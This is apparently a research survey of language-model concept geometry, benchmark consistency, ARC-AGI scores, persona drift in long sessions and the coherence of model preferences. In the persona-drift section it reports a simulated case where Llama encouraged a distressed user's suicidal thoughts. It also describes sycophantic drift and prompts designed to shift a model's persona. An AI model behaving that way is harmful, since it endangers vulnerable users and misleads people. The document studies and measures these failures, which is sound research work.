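*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the effect of context in 23 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It put each of about a thousand words into a neutral sentence and into sentences with a different emphasis, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word, and measured how far and in what direction the word's vector moved.

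Each word moved in its own way as its context changed. The single most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to move less. Context therefore changes how these models represent a concept, rather than just adding noise around a fixed point.

The pattern of movement was still similar across models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model better than chance, using the words that moved like it in another. This suggests that concepts can be flexible without being arbitrary, because different models learn similar ways for context to change them.

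The similarity depended more on capability than on size. Hu and colleagues compared each model with Qwen2.5-32B, which had the best MMLU score. Similarity measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU scores but only 0.31 with size. On a second measure, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. The comparison included smaller Qwen models, which may resemble Qwen2.5-32B because of similar training data, so these figures may overstate the role of capability.

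A model can form an abstraction without being huge or training for long. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, through 400,000 training steps. They looked at which nouns it predicted after verbs such as "give", which take a recipient ("to the public"), and verbs such as "go", which take a destination ("to the airport"). The model began to separate the two classes about 50 steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, both distinctions began to appear at the same time.

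If the model had memorized individual verbs first and generalized later, the order would have been the opposite, as it was for a simple word-counting method on the same text. GPT-2 small is only one model, and verb classes are among the most regular patterns in English, so the result does not show that harder abstractions also come early.

### What abstract words bring to mind

Psychologists study abstract concepts by asking people to list whatever a word brings to mind. For "art", someone might mention a colorful painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. The psychologists then sort the answers into categories such as physical experience, emotion, social situations and word associations.

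In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave this task to 21 language models. The first experiment used 293 abstract nouns. For each noun, they calculated the share of a model's answers in each category, then checked whether those shares varied across nouns as people's did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92.

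The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other inner states less. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The three leading models the team examined in detail, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.30 in the first experiment. Another AI model sorted the answers, but when two of the researchers re-sorted a sample by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

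The human ceiling is slightly inflated because it compares whole groups, and averaging removes individual quirks. But the gap between 0.38 and 0.97 is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

The result changed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings instead of free associations. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to color or touch. The correlation with human ratings rose with model size, and the best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling. Larger models apparently contain more information about how people experience these words, but use it only when asked.

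Neither task shows whether a model's concepts are stable. A model that always associates "justice" with courts and never with anger has an unusual but stable concept of justice.

### Rules that go against habit

Researchers can test whether a model can apply an abstract rule by choosing one that conflicts with familiar patterns of words. For example, the rule might be that every sentence must begin with its last event and end with its first. Someone who understands this rule can use it immediately, but the resulting sentences will be very unlike most of the text a model has seen.

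In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages of this general kind to five models without giving example sentences. "Stochastic parrots" is a phrase from 2021 that many people use for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns. The team generated 50 outputs per model and rule, using three differently worded prompts with the same content for most rules.

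For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but the models also made many errors and still tended strongly toward familiar wording. These results refute the claim that language models can never apply a rule that goes against the statistics of their training text. They do not show how reliably models can do so, and the team did not choose the five models to test the effect of scale or architecture.

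### The same problem in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, measures reliability directly. It has 136 families of four questions each. Questions in a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but share the same underlying task and difficulty. One family asks for the colors of particular letters in a neon sign.

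They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From these runs they estimated how often a model would be right on one attempt, on four out of four attempts at the same question, and on all sixteen attempts in a family. The table shows the percentages for five of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Sixteen attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
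| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they averaged only 86% on whole families, which require all sixteen attempts to be right. A model can fail a family because a rewording misleads it or because it makes a random error on one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would complete only about 61% of families. The best models do much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's results barely vary between attempts at the same question, so nearly all the families it fails contain a question it gets wrong almost every time.

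Such a failure does not usually mean that the model lacks the skill. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with just one question and solved the other three on all six runs. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. These models, from late 2026, show the same kind of failure as the ferry problem.

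Only some of these failures are failures of abstraction. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and a model that miscounts overlapping keys may still understand counting. In another 8%, models answered the familiar version of a question and ignored the detail that had changed, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle. These are the clearest cases of models following a learned pattern instead of solving the problem they were given.

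The benchmark also exaggerates how often rewording makes models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a reworded question only if at least one of seven models had failed it. Individual people answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, which is below the best models' score for one attempt. They did not see the reworded versions, so their consistency across a family is unknown.

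The best models were much more reliable than the cheapest ones, but larger models did not always do better. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon by about five points. Companies also train their models differently, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training compute.

The effect of inference compute is easier to see, because Kelly and colleagues could change a model's reasoning effort without changing its parameters. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55% of families at low effort and 98% at high effort. On vision tasks, it improved only from 67% to 70%. A model can apply a rule more consistently when it has more time to reason, but it cannot easily correct a mistake about what it saw.

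### Working out a rule from a few examples

A model may have seen the rule behind a word problem thousands of times, but each of François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles requires the solver to find a new rule. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around these puzzles, each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained people.

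In 2025, the winning entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25%. The claim that AI cannot infer simple new rules from a handful of examples is therefore out of date. However, the puzzles test stability less directly than *Humanity's First Exam* does, because nobody checks whether a system still solves a puzzle after its colors or shapes have changed.

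The systems' scores depend on much more than model size. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 using a publicly available model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on limited hardware. Several agents write programs to turn the first grid into the second and test them on the examples, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Frieder attributes the score to many choices working together, none of them decisive alone.

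A model can make an abstraction stable by writing it as a program. A program that divides distance by the sum of two speeds correctly calculates when two objects moving toward each other will meet, whether they are trains, ferries or snails. The model still has to recognize that the program applies, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the rule each time.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. The score is based on how many moves the player makes compared with how many people need on their first try. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score rose from 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 to 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. By December, according to Faisal,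 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard scaffold.

The scaffold greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The alternative preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Switching to it raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

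Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any model's parameters. Their scaffold makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has already happened, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this scaffold and 95% with it. A rule that reran weak games at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score raised the second figure somewhat, but it can hardly explain most of the gain.

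### Do small recursive networks owe their scores to architecture?

Some of the most surprising ARC results came from tiny networks. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It keeps a draft answer and separate working notes, and repeatedly passes both through the same network to improve the draft. ARC Prize lists it at about 45% on the first version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

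The recursion, which adds dependent steps without adding parameters, may not explain TRM's performance, because an ordinary transformer can do almost as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which by Vakde's comparison equals the results of TRM and of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier recursive design.

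These systems are trained in a similar way. Vakde's transformer trains on the example grids of the puzzles it will have to solve, but not on the answers. It also learns a separate vector for each puzzle, which lets it share what it learns across puzzles while keeping their rules separate. Since a network without recursion scores nearly as well, this kind of training probably also explains most of the recursive networks' success.

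That conclusion is provisional because the systems differ in many details, and recursion might help when everything else is equal. A controlled experiment would train the same small network with and without recursion, on the same puzzles and with the same compute.

Other small systems also solve some of these puzzles without large-scale pretraining. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters that learned from scratch and scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with no neural network, by searching for short programs that fit the examples. Both results are far below the scores above 85%, and networks trained only on grids have no knowledge of other subjects, such as ferries.

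### When models agree

When separate networks arrive at the same concepts, this suggests that they have discovered something true only if they learned independently. Language models may instead agree because they learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly have similar architectures, and go through similar training afterwards.

*The Grounding Gap* found that models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people in what they associated with abstract words. The pattern the models have in common is wrong as an account of how people understand those words. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that shared training text and methods may be partly responsible.

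Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence because pictures and text are very different sources. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so both reflect what people notice. The agreement that remains after correction is also mostly about which items are related, so two models can both place "ferry" close to "train" and still both subtract the speeds.

Confirming that a rule is correct requires an outside check, such as an answer key, a game that responds to each move, or a proof checker that confirms AI's mathematical results. In one family of spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11.

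## Identity persistence: whether a system keeps the same character and preferences

Even if the laboratory's model now gets the ferries right every time, it may still give careful advice early in a long conversation and agree with whatever the user types by the end. The user would reasonably say the model has changed, even though its parameters are identical at both points.

### Four things called identity

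People use "identity" for at least four properties of an AI system. One is having the same weights. Another is keeping the same character through a conversation, including its manner, opinions and what it is willing to do. A third is continuity between sessions, meaning that earlier conversations affect later ones. A fourth is having preferences that fit together, so that some of the system's choices can be used to predict others.

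Suppose one set of weights serves two users at the same time. It compares mortgages for one of them, and for the other it plays a pirate who hates banks. Then the laboratory replaces the model with a newer one and gives it the old model's notes, which include a promise to warn the first user against refinancing in a hurry. The four properties come apart in these two cases:

| Property | One model, two conversations | New model, old notes |
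|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No |
| Same character | No: one user gets an adviser, the other a pirate | Only if the new model happens to behave like the old one |
| Continuity between sessions | No: neither conversation affects the other | Partly, through whatever the notes contain |
| Preferences that fit together | Unknown until someone compares choices from both conversations | Unknown until someone compares the two models' choices |

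Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two copies of a novel are exactly alike, but burning one leaves the other intact. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, arguing that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be two separate candidates for moral concern. It also mentions rival views about what counts as one individual, which could be a running instance of a model, the persona within that instance, or the persona of the model as a whole. Researchers don't need to settle this question to test whether a system that gives careful advice still does so an hour later.

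In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a language model as a role-player that can produce a vast number of characters and has no single one of its own. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* describes a related view, Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training after pretraining draws out and refines one character, the Assistant. On either view, the same weights can produce an adviser or a pirate, and the text in the context window largely determines which one appears. A test of character therefore has to specify the text that came before it.

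### Do larger models drift more?

Persona drift is a measurable move away from a model's usual character as a conversation or task proceeds. In 2024, scale seemed to make it worse. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had pairs of identical models discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, which psychologists had used to create closeness between people. They tested nine models and gave them no character to play. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, each model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires covering 40 traits.

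The table shows how many of the 40 traits did not change by a statistically significant amount, with each model's size in brackets.

| Family | Smallest model | Next | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | – |
| Qwen2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | – |

The smallest model was the most stable in every family, but stability did not always fall as size increased. Llama 405B did no worse than Llama 70B, despite having almost six times the parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept only seven traits and GPT-4o only five, though OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

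The transcripts suggest that the small models may have been stable because they showed little character that could change. Two of the ten main topics in their answers were about being an AI, while none of the larger models' top ten were. The small models tended to decline a personal question or explain the concept in general terms, whereas the larger ones answered and invented details about their own lives. Once a model has written that it had a happy childhood, that sentence is in its context window, and later answers can build on it.

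Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small models were explaining concepts instead of taking part. To test whether small models are steadier or only abstaining, a researcher would have to give small and large models the same definite character and see which kept it longer. Choi and colleagues assigned characters only to GPT-4o and Llama 405B. Llama kept 16 traits with outgoing, goal-oriented characters and 10 with emotionally sensitive ones, compared with 7 before. GPT-4o kept 2 and 6 respectively, compared with 5 before. A definite character apparently helped Llama and did little for GPT-4o, but the experiment included no small models, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

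Larger models are more consistent, not less, in tests that do not invite them to talk about their lives. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues gave 21 models a standard questionnaire about values after short conversations on unrelated topics, including chess, grammar and a joke. They then correlated each model's ranking of ten values after one topic with its ranking after another. With no character assigned, the correlation was 0.73 for Qwen-72B and 0.18 for Qwen-7B. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, likewise reports that larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave more reliable personality scores.

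Training after pretraining also had a large effect on stability. Every fine-tuned model that Kovač and colleagues tested without an assigned character was more stable than its base version. For the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.47 with no change in size.

Small models tend to answer as an AI, which probably explains much of the 2024 result. It may not explain all of it, because a larger model can be steadier after three messages about chess and still respond more strongly to 36 rounds of intimate conversation.

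### A direction for the Assistant

Questionnaires measure what a model writes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for character in the internal vectors of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3.

Each model was instructed to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each. Averaging the vectors over a role's answers gave a typical vector for that role. In all three models, these typical vectors differed most along a direction with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was close to the professional end.

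The team then defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = (average Assistant vector) − (average role vector)

and used a reply's position along it to measure how Assistant-like the reply was. Position affects behavior as well as describing it. When Lu and colleagues pushed the vectors away from the Assistant end, Qwen, in the role of an economist, gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Without the push, it had answered that it was a language model developed in China.

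The drift experiments used other AI models to play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than changing slowly as the word "drift" suggests. That message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If the user in the conversation about machine consciousness asked for a checklist, the model would probably move back towards the Assistant. Earlier turns still have an indirect effect, because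 they influence what the user writes next.

The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. Lu and colleagues applied it to base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had no assistant training. Pushing these models towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants. Later training appears to move a model to one region of a space of characters it already has, and to hold it there only loosely.

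A fairly simple change to the network's calculation holds it more firmly. At certain layers, the team replaced each vector h with

h − v × min( h · v − τ, 0 )

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h · v is the vector's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a vector is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and moves the vector back to 5. A vector at 6 stays where it is. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four ability tests overall. It required neither a larger model nor more training.

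### Character in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is very short for a programming agent. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, with up to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points they copied the session so far, told the model to set its task aside, asked it one unrelated question, and discarded the copy. This let them test the model's character repeatedly without affecting the session.

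Five questions made up their main test, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model in a fresh chat may answer that it has no preferences. After a long session, one answer was "Python—the feedback loop is instant". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 0, for a complete departure from the usual assistant manner, to 3, for none. The team asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure, and calculated

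drift = score after filler − score after the real session

In the broadest comparison, 23 models each continued from the same session, a single Claude Code job of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Scores fell by at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. Claude had written the agent's side of that session, so models from other companies may partly have been copying Claude's tone, and they may behave differently after a long session of their own.

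Model size did not predict the drop. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same company, using product line to infer relative size where sizes are unpublished.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83 | Opus 4.1: −0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65 | GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 0.27 | Mistral Large: 0.50 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15 | Command A: 0.47 |
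| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano: 0.33 | Nemotron Super 120B: 0.83 |

Ding and colleagues describe Opus 4.1's apparent steadiness as an important open question. Its low starting score may be part of the answer. It averaged only 0.88 out of 3 after filler, so it was already expressing preferences freely before it saw any real session, and its score had little room to fall. The small models of 2024 were the reverse case, since they had no personal manner to lose. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session.

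The comparison offers almost no evidence about architecture. Qwen 3 Next, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, dropped by 0.30, and Qwen 3 235B, an ordinary transformer, dropped by 0.40. But Qwen 3 Next started at only 1.05, and the two models also differ in size and training.

Drift appeared early and then mostly stopped growing. Sonnet 4.5's score was 0.68 lower after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6's score had dropped almost not at all after five steps, but was 0.68 lower after 25. Software for long sessions periodically replaces older text with a summary to free up space in the context window. Across 169 of these replacements, the summaries neither removed nor increased the drift.

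The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When the team tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.17 points. Four other AI judges scored the same kind of data, and the five averages ranged from a drop of 0.17 to a rise of 0.12, with a combined drop of 0.04. Sonnet 5 may therefore have no meaningful overall drift. The judges did agree that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the team added newer models and measured drops of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. All three are very capable, so high capability does not guarantee either stability or drift.

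### What causes the change?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews two common explanations for why models abandon an assigned character. One is that the model attends less to its original instructions as the conversation grows and those instructions become a smaller share of the text. The other is sycophancy, the tendency to give users the agreeable answers that training rewarded.

If fading attention caused drift, drift should grow as a session gets longer, but it did not in the coding sessions. Most snapshots gave the model only part of the session, which could have hidden slow growth, but a rerun with complete histories found no growth either. Fading attention may still explain drift in characters that a user assigns at the start of a conversation, where researchers have seen a steady decline.

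In the control conditions, parts of a real session in shuffled order lowered the scores about as much as the session itself, and so did a real session on an unrelated task. The drop therefore does not depend on a particular shared history. Filler lowered the scores less, so real working dialogue has some effect of its own. But having a lot of text of any kind before the question may explain much of the difference from a fresh chat. In one set of controls, scores after real sessions were 0.20 points below those after filler and 0.68 points below those with no earlier text.

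There was essentially no drop on questions with factual answers, such as seven times eight, and very little on questions such as "Who are you?" After thousands of steps, the models still gave their names and described themselves as AI. They had become chattier and more willing to state preferences, which is a shallow change in character.

It can still cause trouble for software that depends on exact output. When told to write one command and nothing else, four Claude models broke the format 18 to 53 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler. Newer models mostly passed similar tests.

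A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models close to the top score. It stated that an AI has no aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a bare, correctly formatted answer. In a test on Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without the reminder and 2.91 with it. A similarly structured exchange about converting units raised the average to 2.00, so about a third of the improvement came from any brief, orderly exchange. Stating the instructions twice, with no example, worked as well as the reminder.

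From the reminder, the model can also learn which answers the judge will reward. Its success therefore shows that instructions still work late in a session, but is weaker evidence that an earlier character has come back. Ding and colleagues also used another team's Assistant Axis to push Qwen 3 32B's vectors back towards the Assistant. The vectors moved as intended, but the judged scores did not recover. The internal and judged measures evidently track different properties, although both teams call what they measure persona drift.

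### Where conversations settle

Long conversations between two copies of a model may end in a predictable way. Anthropic found in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to near-wordless symbols. It called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, where an attractor is a state that a changing system tends to reach from many starting points.

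Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in ordinary debate. Seven models each debated a copy of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, and an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so for 10. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. The debates began in much the same place and ended in a different region for each model.

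The main measure of separation makes the differences between models look more certain than they are. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and its nearest neighbor's by the spread of the first model's own replies. A score above 1 is meant to show separation, and all eight models scored above 1. But the average distance always includes the first model's own spread, so the score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical distributions of replies would score 2. Four of the eight scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence. Debates with different random seeds returned to similar regions, and models still separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

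When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved towards its partner's region, but some moved further than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced other models, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

When a user assigns a model a character, the model gradually returns to its usual one. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models' personality scores moved away from those of the assigned character and towards the scores they had without one. If the laboratory's model plays a pirate for 200 turns, it will probably sound more like an assistant by the end. The default character can therefore persist even when an assigned one does not, though the default can also give way in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

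### When self-reports stay the same

Drift does not appear on every measure. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. During 18-turn conversations, each model filled in a questionnaire about itself three times, and three AI judges rated the symptoms displayed in its replies. The questionnaire and the judges' ratings both used a scale from 0 to 36.

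Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-report changed by no more than 0.2 points at any of the three symptom levels, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5 points for high-symptom characters and 2.4 for moderate ones. The models continued to describe the character they had been given but displayed it less and less. The size of the decline varied widely between models. For high-symptom characters, ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

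One explanation is that the description of the character stays in the context window, where a model can consult it to fill in the questionnaire. But over 18 turns of conversation with a neutral partner, the model has less and less reason to stay in character. A new model with an old model's notes could do equally well on the questionnaire. Its answers would then show that it had read the notes, but not whether it behaved like its predecessor.

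Self-reports and behavior also differed when the models had no character to play. They gave themselves an average of 14.7 points for symptoms, while the judges gave them 2.2. A questionnaire can therefore produce steady scores that do not match how a model behaves.

Personality scores may be steady only in a neutral setting. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that bare models' scores varied little from trial to trial. When the researchers told the systems that they were in various locations, AutoGen, a scaffold for running agents, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several of them. The shifts for bare models were smaller, so an agent can have a less stable character than the model inside it.

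### Fitting a model's preferences to one scale

A system's character includes its preferences, which can conflict even if its manner never changes. Suppose a model prefers a bicycle to a parrot, a parrot to a kayak, and a kayak to a bicycle. We couldn't predict from these preferences which it would choose if offered all three.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for such conflicts. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. Models may favor whichever option comes first, so the team asked every question in both orders and combined the answers, which means a model that always picks the first option counts as having no preference.

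They then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. They allowed these values to vary at random, so that an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If a bicycle has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the bicycle 76% of the time. A good fit to hundreds of different outcomes means that a single scale of value can summarize the model's choices.

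The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the one with the kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The utilities also predicted some open-ended choices. On questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the best models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

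The team attributes this consistency to scale. But for much of the evidence, they ranked the models by their scores on the MMLU exam questions, which depend on data and training methods as well as on parameters. The results therefore link consistent preferences to capability more directly than to size.

### Value ladders

Fitting a scale to a fixed list of choices does not show how a model will respond when the options change. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from the same collection and expanded each into seven versions, ranked from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. The versions of a bicycle might range from a rusty one with a bent wheel to a superb one. If a model prefers the ordinary bicycle to a parrot, it should prefer the superb bicycle to the parrot at least as often.

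After another AI model checked the ladders, 100 remained. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's version as that version improved from step one to step seven. A curve passed if it never went down. For the six models tested both with and without reasoning, the table shows the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage with a statistically reliable trend from one end of the ladder to the other.

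| Model | Passed, without → with reasoning | Reliable trend, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 → 58.2 | 86.1 → 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 → 74.3 | 82.3 → 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.2 → 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 → 74.0 | 89.6 → 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 80.1 | 63.5 → 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size of GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it. Larger models did not consistently do better, since Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.5's lower score shows that reasoning does not always help.

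When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. They were inconsistent only when comparing a step with something outside the ladder. The inconsistency was worst for subjects such as religion and personal freedom, though only one of the 100 ladders is about religion and only three are about personal freedom.

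Reasoning may have improved consistency partly by making some choices more absolute. A model that always or never picks the ladder's version produces a flat curve, and flat curves pass. A flat curve can be sensible, since someone may prefer any bicycle, even a rusty one, to a parrot, but it does not show that the model responds to improvements. For all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the fewest reliable trends, and its average curves were notably flat.

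GLM-4.5's base version passed only 10.1% of the time, so training after pretraining probably contributes to the consistency. Its contribution may be smaller than the gap suggests, because the two figures are not fully comparable. The base model's preferences came directly from its token probabilities, which register dips far too small to appear in 20 yes-or-no trials.

### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

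Fewer than 1% of sets formed cycles in the largest models of 2025, yet about 40% of value ladders failed on average in 2026. These figures are compatible because the tests set very different standards. A value ladder has six steps and fails if any one of them goes down. If each step had an independent 92% chance of not going down, only 61% of ladders would pass.

A ladder can fail without containing a cycle. Suppose a model chooses an ordinary bicycle over a parrot in 19 of 20 trials, and a slightly better bicycle over the parrot in 18 of 20. The curve goes down, so the ladder fails, even though the model clearly prefers both bicycles to the parrot. In a cycle, the model would prefer the ordinary bicycle to the parrot, the better bicycle to the ordinary one, and the parrot to the better bicycle. Ajayi and colleagues describe incoherence as cycles like this, but their pass rates also treat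 milder cases as failures.

Even a model that fits the utility function perfectly can fail a ladder. If the parrot has an average utility of 0 and a spread of 1, and the ordinary bicycle has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the bicycle 81% of the time. If the better bicycle has an average of 1.2 but a spread of 1.5, the figure drops to 75%. The dip occurs because the model's judgment of the better bicycle is less predictable, even though the model values it more on average.

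Mazeika and colleagues therefore measured whether a model has a consistent overall ranking of very different outcomes, while the ladders measure whether its choices respond in an orderly way to small improvements. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. An agent's owner may need both, because real decisions often involve options that differ only slightly from ones the agent has handled before.

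The two papers also reach different conclusions about scale, but neither isolates its effect. Models with high MMLU scores differ from the rest in many ways besides size. The smaller GPT-5.4 models may have learned partly from a larger model's outputs, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that such training could itself make preferences more consistent. A large, recent model does not always do better on the ladders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with no reasoning mode, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning switched on.

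## Long-range coherence: whether long tasks hold together

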